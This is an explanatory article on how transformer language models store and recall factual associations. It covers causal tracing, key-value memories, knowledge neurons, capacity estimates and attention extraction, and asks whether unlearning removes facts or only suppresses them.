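# Where language models store facts, and whether stored facts can be suppressed, edited or removed

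## What it means for a language model to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers in its matrices, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Much of that text states facts, so a model that fits it well also completes many factual sentences correctly. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat the words "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and told it not to say the irrelevant word "floor". The model answered "California" 96.3% of the time.

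The model computes the answer from weights that it also uses for many other sentences. No part of it contains that sentence as a record that someone could look up and delete. This makes it hard to say where in the model the fact is, and harder still to tell whether it is gone.

### From a prompt to a probability

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The split differs between models: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers (2,560 of them in Google's Gemma-3-4B), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector for token $i$ after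 layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its feed-forward layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention heads copy information from some tokens to others. A head working at one token can use information from that token and earlier ones, but not later ones. At the token "Bridge", the model has processed only "The Golden Gate Bridge", so its computation there cannot depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about the state, the colour or the year of opening. The prediction comes from the vector at "of", the last token. Attention therefore has to carry information about the bridge from the subject's tokens to the end of the prompt, because no other part of the network can move information between tokens.

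The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Because layers only ever add, Wang and colleagues could write the whole prediction as a function of one sum:

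$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(\sum_i r_i\right)\right)$$

Each $r_i$ is one component's contribution at the last token. Llama-2-7b has 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 feed-forward layers. If we ignore the normalisation step, which rescales the total, each component adds its own positive or negative amount to the score of "California". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) similarly splits a token's score into the contributions that each attention block and feed-forward block wrote to the residual stream.

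### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Golden Gate Bridge, is in the state of, California). A prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

One correct completion is weak evidence that a model holds the triple. California is a reasonable guess for many American landmarks, and the words around a name can suggest the answer. Meng and colleagues found an example of the latter in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model completed a prompt by saying that a certain person plays the piano, it seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt and hardly at all on the person's name.

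They built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to separate a fact from its wording. Each record contains a true triple (subject, relation and object), a prompt, and a false object that would fit the same relation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a record about the Autonomous University of Madrid, in which the true object is "Spain" and the false one is "Sweden". Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt, preceded by unrelated text that should not change the answer. Ten further prompts ask about neighbouring subjects, which share the true object, such as the Spanish district of Ripollès for the university or the Louvre for the Eiffel Tower.

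The dataset includes the false object to test knowledge editing, which changes the object a model gives for one subject and relation without changing its other answers. After a good edit, the model should answer the paraphrases with "Sweden" and still place Ripollès in Spain.

CounterFact lists facts about the world, and a given model may not hold all of them. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of test cases. Studies of storage therefore first remove facts that the model doesn't appear to hold. Hase and colleagues started with a tenth of the dataset and ended with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly.

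### Readable information and used information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal vectors. To test whether a landmark's state can be read at the token "Bridge", researchers could collect the vectors for several hundred landmarks, train the probe to name the state from most of them, and check it on the rest.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed what such results can show. A probe with enough capacity may memorise its training examples, in which case high accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones. Even with good controls, a probe's success shows that the vectors correlate with the property but not that the model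 uses the property to make its prediction, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Like a probe, it reads the vector without changing it, so it can't show whether the model uses the information there.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal vectors during a run to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple version. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one vector with its counterpart from the Louvre run, and checks how the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" change. If the answer moves towards Paris,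 that vector carried information about the landmark and the later layers used it. Repeating this at every layer and token maps where the model carries that information. Causal tracing is a variant that corrupts the subject with noise and restores clean vectors one place at a time.

The choice of prompts determines which components patching finds. Patching between the Louvre and the Colosseum finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" finds the parts that select the attribute. The direction of copying also matters. Putting a clean vector into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, and putting a corrupted vector into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. These tests can disagree when components are redundant. If either of two components can supply "Rome" alone, corrupting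 one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such redundancy in real models, where backup heads become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one measurement they cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss. Finding no effect from patching one component is therefore poor evidence that it plays no part.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, applied both kinds of method to the same vectors. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where "Texas" is the intermediate step to "Austin". Using a refined lens, they could read the state at the city's token from about layer 7 of 34, and at the last token from layer 23. They then replaced the part of the vector that read as the state with the part that would read as another state. This swap produced the other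 state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs at the city's token, but in at most 8% at the last token. Readings alone would not have revealed this difference, because they would have shown "Texas" in both places. The swap depends on the quality of the lens that defines it, and the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of question.

The same lens can also miss information that the model is using. On prompts that asked for antonyms or translations, it ranked the key word far down the list at the word's own token, yet copying the whole vector from another prompt changed the answer 80–88% of the time.

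### Three meanings of "where"

The question "where is the fact?" can mean which weights encode it, at which token and layer it becomes available during a run, or where changing the weights would alter it. These three questions can have different answers.

A language model's weights stay the same whatever the prompt. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, uses an idealised feed-forward layer to illustrate how weights store a fact. When the feature for "Michael Jordan" becomes active, the weights leading out of it add "plays basketball" to the vector. The weights hold this association even while the model is processing a soup recipe. Beckmann compares it to a dispositional belief, which a person has even when not thinking about it, and contrasts it with the features active in a particular run. In real models, features overlap across many neurons, so we should not expect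 to find one weight per fact.

Availability, by contrast, exists only during a run, and its location changes as the run proceeds. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of Russia, but replaced the vector at "Russia" with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Japan. The answer became "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 the replacement had no effect, because the relevant information had already passed to later tokens. Probes and activation patching give evidence about where information is available, but identifying the weights that put it there requires a further inference.

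Changes at many places in the model may alter the fact. An adjustment close to the output could lower the score of "California" after any mention of the bridge but leave the association in earlier layers intact. Hase and colleagues found that the strength of causal tracing at a layer is almost no help in predicting how well an edit at that layer works. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored at the edited spot.

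### Four tests of whether a fact is gone

The weakest test of whether a model has lost a fact is whether an ordinary prompt still produces the answer. An instruction can suppress the answer without changing any weights. When Wang and colleagues forbade Llama-2 to say the correct word, the odds of the correct answer were on average more than a thousand times lower than when they forbade an incorrect one.

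A rewording test adds paraphrases and indirect questions, such as asking for the capital of the state that the bridge is in, to catch changes that affect only a particular wording. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines models after unlearning, which means further training or weight changes intended to make a model lose chosen information. The models had learned facts about fictitious authors. Unlearning strongly suppressed the sentence in which the model normally gave an author's name, but the model still gave the name in response to a prompt with a different form, with a leakage score of about 0.9.

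Both tests need a check on unrelated facts, because a model too damaged to answer anything would pass them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares six unlearning methods and concludes that such methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much else.

The internal-vector test uses probes, lenses or patching to look for a fact inside the model, rather than relying on its answers. It can detect facts that a model has been instructed to withhold. Earlier experiments cited in *What do your logits know?* (2026) found such facts in lens readings of the middle layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows, in a model built for measurement, that an output can disappear while the feature behind it survives. Training changed only the readout, and in some cases adjusting a single bias term restored the output. *Suppression or Deletion*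 (2026) applies 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers, restores selected internal features, and counts a class as suppressed if the classifier then recognises it again. Showing whether language models behave the same way would require separate evidence.

A model that passes the internal-vector test may still hold the fact, because a lens can miss information that the model uses. A model may also fail the test only because the probe was trained on the fact in question and learned "California" from its training labels, so the test has to use landmarks that the probe has not seen.

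In the relearning test, the strictest of the four, researchers train the model briefly after unlearning and measure how quickly the lost information returns. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used this test to measure how much knowledge common methods had hidden rather than removed. Further training recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method evaluated, when the information came from pretraining and unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

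Suppression stops a model from stating a fact when asked directly, but at least one of the other tests can still recover it. Removal makes recovering the fact as hard as teaching it to a comparable model that was never trained on it. This definition of removal is stricter than some authors' definitions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning on three levels: absence from the outputs, weakened internal representations, and absence from both outputs and representations. A model could reach the third level on every available measure and still relearn the fact faster than the comparison model learns it.

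The relearning test needs a comparison with a model that never saw the fact, because almost any model will learn where a bridge is if someone trains it on the answer. A true comparison model has to be trained from scratch on the same data minus the fact, and unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. For a landmark as famous as this one, it would also mean finding every text that reveals its location.

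## How feed-forward layers store facts

Whether a fact can be removed from a model depends partly on how the weights store it. Most research on this question has focused on feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### Keys and values

A feed-forward layer takes in a token's vector $x$ and computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

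where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $u_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, the same calculation becomes a sum over the layer's neurons:

$$m = \sum_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x)\,u_j$$

The product $w_j \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to $w_j$, so each row detects a pattern. Applying the nonlinear function to this product gives the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the column $u_j$ the layer adds to the residual stream. The model scores tokens by multiplying the final vector by $W_U$, so adding $u_j$ raises the score of any token whose row in $W_U$ points in a similar direction. In an idealised case, one row would respond to the vector at "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", and the corresponding column would raise the score of "California".

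Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the rows keys and the columns values. They studied them in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for repeated patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower nine layers were mostly superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the higher layers more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

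The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to find its highest-scoring token, then compared that token with the one that followed the text that best activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, possibly because those layers produce output in a form that the output matrix can't decode directly. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%) but still leaves most values unexplained.

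A layer's output usually depended on more than one value. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the top-ranked token in the layer's total output was not the top-ranked token of any single value. The experiment gives good evidence that keys detect patterns, but weaker evidence about facts, because a pattern such as "text ending in 'substitutes'" is not a fact.

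### A matrix as a memory

A simpler model with no nonlinear function, the linear associative memory, shows how one matrix can hold many facts. Each fact has a key vector $k_i$, which stands for the subject and relation, and a value vector $v_i$, which stands for the object. We want a matrix $W$ that returns $v_i$ when given $k_i$.

For one fact, the outer product $v k^\top$ does this. Multiplying it by any vector $x$ gives $v\,(k \cdot x)$, which is the value scaled by how closely $x$ matches the key. If the key has length 1, then $k$ itself returns exactly $v$. To store more facts, we add their outer products:

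$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Looking up fact $j$ then gives

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

The first term is the wanted value. The second is cross-talk from all the other facts, and it vanishes if the keys are at right angles to one another.

Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge has the key (1, 0) and the Everglades have the key (0, 1), with the value (1, 0) for "California" and (0, 1) for "Florida". The memory is

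$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and each key returns its own state. Now suppose the Hollywood Sign has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both. The matrix returns (0.6, 0.8), so "Florida" beats "California" by 0.8 to 0.6, although nobody has stored anything about the sign.

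We can correct this by storing the sign's true state, which means adding the outer product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8):

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.8\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sign now returns (1.6, 0.8), so the memory correctly answers "California". But the Everglades now return (0.8, 1), so Florida's lead has shrunk from 1 to 0.2. Adding one more Californian landmark with the same overlap would make the memory answer "California" for the Everglades. Overlap also makes such a matrix hard to edit, because any change made for one key affects every key that overlaps with it.

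A space has room for as many keys at right angles to each other as it has dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, it also has room for many more keys that are nearly at right angles, so the cross-talk from each is small. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a memory that relies on this. Given the vector for one token, its matrix returns a weighted mixture of the tokens likely to come next.

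The nonlinear function in a real layer can also remove cross-talk. Suppose we give each of the three landmarks its own neuron, use the landmark's key as that neuron's row, and subtract a threshold of 0.85 before applying ReLU. The Everglades match their own key with strength 1 and the sign's key with strength 0.8, so only their own neuron stays above zero. The same holds for the other two landmarks. This makes retrieval clean but requires one neuron per fact.

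Training can produce such sums without anyone designing them. In a linear layer, each step of gradient descent adds the outer product of an error signal and the layer's input to the weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to write a trained linear layer as a key-value system over its training data. The keys are training inputs rather than facts, so a fact that appears in a thousand sentences contributes to a thousand keys.

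### Looking for facts in single neurons

If real models kept one neuron per fact, or a few, researchers could find a fact by finding its neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this in BERT-base, an older Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence. They gave each neuron a score for its part in a correct answer:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{a}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{a})}{\partial a}\,d\alpha$$

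Here $\bar{a}$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(a)$ is the probability of the correct answer when an experimenter fixes the activation at $a$. For each fact, the researchers kept the neurons that scored high for most of its wordings and called them knowledge neurons.

Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000. The number is small partly because they adjusted a threshold until the average fell between two and five. The neurons were fairly specific, however. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

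Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. Some of the drop was expected because Dai and colleagues selected the neurons using the integral above, which equals $P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$, the probability lost when a neuron is set to zero. Most of the probability remained with the neurons at zero, so other parts of the model must also have supported the answer.

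They also tried rewriting facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer then ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons influence the answer, but it is weak evidence that they contain the fact.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to fully explain, neuron by neuron, how a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. They studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and isolated five feed-forward layers that performed most of the recall for athletes with two-token names. These layers received the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and a linear readout of their output could identify the sport with 86% accuracy.

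Facts about a person are hard to look up from the sum of their first-name and last-name vectors. The vectors for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" add up to the same total as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so a neuron that responds directly to each name's sum and fires for both basketball players must also fire for at least one of the mixed-up names. The model therefore needs an earlier nonlinear step to detect when a particular first name and last name occur together.

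The team first tested whether single neurons perform this check and directly output everything the model has stored about the athlete. If so, the same neurons should matter for all facts about one person. The team disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, but a neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. The neurons that output the sport also relied on earlier layers. The median neuron's own nonlinear function produced only about 23% of its extra response to the full name.

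Another hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to all the others, as a linear memory needs for its keys, and that later layers then look up the sport. The early layers did break up much of the additive structure of the names. But when probes were trained on their output to name an unseen athlete's sport, accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. It should have stayed at chance if those layers only scrambled the names. The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and couldn't settle whether a looser version was true.

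One neuron did respond more to baseball players than to other athletes. Disabling it raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron was not specific to baseball, since it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

The study did not explain how the weights map each name to the right sport. The weights may simply act as a very large lookup table, since nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball. The study also had only about 1,500 athletes to account for some 50,000 neurons, so many different explanations could have fitted the data.

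The key-value account can still be correct despite this result, because a key can be a direction spread across many neurons. Beckmann points out that the weight matrix still maps such a direction to a definite output. The association is then between directions rather than individual neurons.

### How much fits into the weights

Measurements of capacity suggest why using one neuron per fact would be a poor way to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies that gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, among other details. Because these details were random, the researchers could calculate exactly how much information they contained, which was 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

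To find out how much of it a model had stored, they looked at the model's loss on the names and details alone and ignored the ordinary words around them. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the capacity in bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0 / e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0 / e^{p_2})}{P}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the losses on each. A model that gives every detail with certainty has $p_2 = 0$ and gets credit for all 47.6 bits. A model that guesses evenly among all the combinations gets none.

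After training on each fact 1,000 times, models of very different shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After training on each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When the training data also contained seven parts of uninformative text to one part of biography, still with 100 presentations of each fact, capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20.

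Specifying which of 50 states a landmark is in takes about 5.6 bits, or roughly three parameters at the higher rate. A neuron in Pythia-2.8B has 5,120 weights in its row and column together. Reserving a neuron for that one fact would waste almost all of its weights, so training a model to store many facts should favor sharing weights among them.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained some models without feed-forward layers. When each fact was presented 1,000 times during training, capacity stayed close to 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. With 100 presentations, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. An ordinary model may still store most of its facts in its feed-forward layers. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) also cites work suggesting that attention layers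 may encode some facts.

A higher estimate comes from Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, who trained small models on sequences of random tokens. They treated memorisation as compression. If a dataset $X$ takes $H(X)$ bits to write down, and $H(X \mid \hat\theta)$ bits for someone who has the trained model $\hat\theta$, then the model has memorised the difference:

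$$\text{mem} = H(X) - H(X \mid \hat\theta)$$

They enlarged the dataset until this number stopped growing, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

The two estimates measure different things. Morris and colleagues used random sequences, which have no grammar to learn, and counted every token towards the total. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies, which also required learning how the sentences work, but did not count that learning in their estimate. They also checked that their models could use the stored details to answer questions after further training, whereas Morris and colleagues required only that a model predict its training sequences well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Many facts appear rarely in a commercial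 model's training data, and among much irrelevant text, so the model's usable factual knowledge is probably well below that range.

### Layers built to hold facts

Another way to study storage is to write down the weights of a feed-forward layer directly, without training, and prove how many facts it can hold. There is a simple limit on how cheap this can be. If there are $F$ subjects and $V$ possible objects, there are $V^F$ different ways to assign one to the other. A layer with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, and it needs a separate setting for each assignment. Therefore

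$$P \geq \frac{F \log_2 V}{b}$$

For 1,000 landmarks in 50 states, at 2 bits per parameter, this comes to just over 2,800 parameters.

Trained models come close to this rate of growth, but earlier constructions provably did not. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that achieves this rate for some sets of vectors. The first part of the layer turns each key into a short code, and the second part expands the code into a vector that scores the right object highest. The layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the previous best construction.

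Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, started instead from the linear memory $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ and reduced its cross-talk by squaring the overlap between keys. In the example with three landmarks, the overlap of 0.8 between the Everglades and the Hollywood Sign becomes 0.64, and Florida's lead over California grows from 0.2 to 0.36. Small overlaps shrink much more: 0.1 becomes 0.01. A layer with $m$ neurons and vectors of length $d$ can approximate this squaring using random input weights. For evenly spread keys and values, the smallest lead that any correct answer has over a wrong one is then at least

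$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Since the number of parameters grows with $md$, the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the parameters, falling short only by a logarithmic factor. That is the best growth rate possible when each fact may have a different object.

The size of the lead matters because attention passes on an imperfect copy of the key. When Garcia and colleagues placed a trained fact-storing layer behind an attention layer, the combination kept making mistakes even after the feed-forward layer could answer every question correctly on its own. It became reliable only once the leads were well above zero. Dugan and colleagues had similarly found that the more facts a layer holds for its size, the harder it is for the rest of a transformer to use.

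These proofs show that feed-forward layers can store facts about as compactly as trained models appear to, but not that trained models store them this way, because very different weights can give the same answers. For example, Huang and colleagues use a construction with three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. It also answers every question correctly, but would need three million neurons for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers.

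Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, any layer of this type can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of its inputs and outputs. The result holds for almost any such layer, including ones that do not look up facts, so it does not show that real models work as the theory says. The layer they construct also differs from trained layers in its capacity, and they compute its output weights from a complete list of the facts, which is not available during training. To show that a language model uses such a scheme, researchers would have to find it in the model's weights, and Nanda and colleagues could not do so even for facts about only three sports.

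## How a stored fact reaches the answer

Researchers can follow a fact through a run of the model without knowing how the weights encode it. At the start, the vectors at the tokens of "The Space Needle" hold little more than the tokens' identities. By the end, the vector at the last token of the prompt yields "Seattle". In between, the model has to retrieve the city, and attention has to move it to the last token.

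### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find which internal vectors matter most in producing the answer. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the experimenter saves every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens so that the model can no longer identify the subject. The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter restores one saved vector at a chosen token and layer and lets the model compute everything after it as usual.

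Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise is

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

and the indirect effect of the vector $h_i^{(l)}$, at token $i$ after layer $l$, is the part of the loss that restoring it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Hase and colleagues give an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The clean run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the subject reduced this to 0.001, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.5, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.499. Because the rest of the subject stays corrupted, a large indirect effect means that this one vector carries much of the information about the subject that the model needs to answer.

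Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise reduced the probability of the correct answer from about 27% to 8.5%. Restoring a late vector at the last token of the prompt brought the answer back, as expected, because the model computes its prediction at that position. Unexpectedly, restoring a middle-layer vector at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") also helped. Restoring the vector after layer 15 at that token raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average.

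Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. Restoring only their outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, the researchers restored a vector at that token but held the outputs of the feed-forward layers there at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept it. The vectors from the lowest layers therefore seem to matter because the middle feed-forward layers turn them into something later layers can use. Meng and colleagues proposed that these feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject, that their outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in later layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt.

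The figure of 6.6 points comes from restoring ten consecutive feed-forward layers at once. Restoring a single layer had a negligible effect, so even the original experiment located facts in a stretch of layers.

Some facts differ from the averages. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive vector was at "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Hase and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J and found that many had their strongest effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which common editing methods change. The strength of a trace at a layer also barely predicts how well an edit there will work.

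### From the subject to the last token

Causal tracing finds vectors that can restore an answer, but it doesn't show when the information leaves them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this by blocking attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to $-\infty$ makes that token's weight zero, so no information can pass from it through that head. The researchers blocked attention from the last token to the subject in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, or five of the 28 layers of GPT-J, and repeated this at every depth. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model.

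Cutting the last token off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In earlier layers, cutting it off from the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%. The last token therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

Geva and colleagues used these and other experiments to describe recall in three stages. For example, the model completes the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". First, the early layers add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation, ownership, moves to the prompt's last token. Finally, attention heads at the prompt's last token use the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's vector.

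To measure enrichment, the researchers applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They calculated what share of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the list from layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The average share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, whereas the average of the subject's initial vectors gave only 4.1%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that token reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. When the relation comes after the subject, the model has to retrieve many facts it won't need.

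To study extraction, the researchers looked at what each attention layer added to the last token. In 68.2% of prompts, the highest-scoring token in at least one attention layer's output was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not just copying the most prominent word there. Extraction also depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers a less processed version of the subject's vector, from an earlier layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

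Some attention heads appear to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a subject token to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. Removing a fact from the feed-forward layers alone could therefore leave part of it behind.

The evidence for the three stages has gaps. The logit lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, and blocking attention does not stop information that has already reached the last token by another route. In nearly a third of prompts, no attention layer put the answer first, so the three stages describe the usual process, not every case.

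### Adding up the answer

The extraction stage suggests that the relation picks out one attribute and leaves the others behind. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each attention head directly raised the score of each possible answer, and split this amount according to the token that the head took its information from. If we ignore normalisation, a head's contribution to the score of answer $t$ is

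$$\sum_j \alpha_j \; W_U[t] \cdot (W_{VO}\, h_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$, $h_j$ is the vector there, $W_{VO}$ is the matrix that the head applies to it, and $W_U[t]$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $t$. The terms for the subject's tokens give one part of the contribution and the terms for the relation's tokens give another.

When a model is given the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads draw at least ten times as much from the subject (the Colosseum) as from the relation ("country of"). Chughtai and colleagues call these subject heads. They raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads draw mainly on "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward layers at the last token also raise the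 scores of many countries. "Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation raise it, while only one of them raises "Rome" or "Spain".

Subject heads add their attributes even when the prompt requires a different one. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still raised the score of "basketball". The model had retrieved the sport and passed it to the last token, and would have answered "basketball" if other words had not scored higher.

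Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The model answers "true" if the total is positive. The number 12 scores 0.5, 8 and 9 each score −0.5, and 7 scores −1.5, so the model gets all four right, although neither component tests for divisibility by 6.

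The same example shows how an answer can disappear without anything being lost. If we change the constant from −1.5 to −2.1, the score for 12 falls to −0.1 and the model answers "false", but both components still work as before. Changing the constant back restores every answer. An adjustment near a language model's output could hide a fact in the same way.

Additive recall may also help explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" tends to fail when asked about B. The route that Chughtai and colleagues found starts with enrichment at A's tokens and ends with a head that outputs B. Training that strengthens this route doesn't strengthen a route from B to A. The model may have learned the two directions separately, so someone trying to remove a fact may need to test both.

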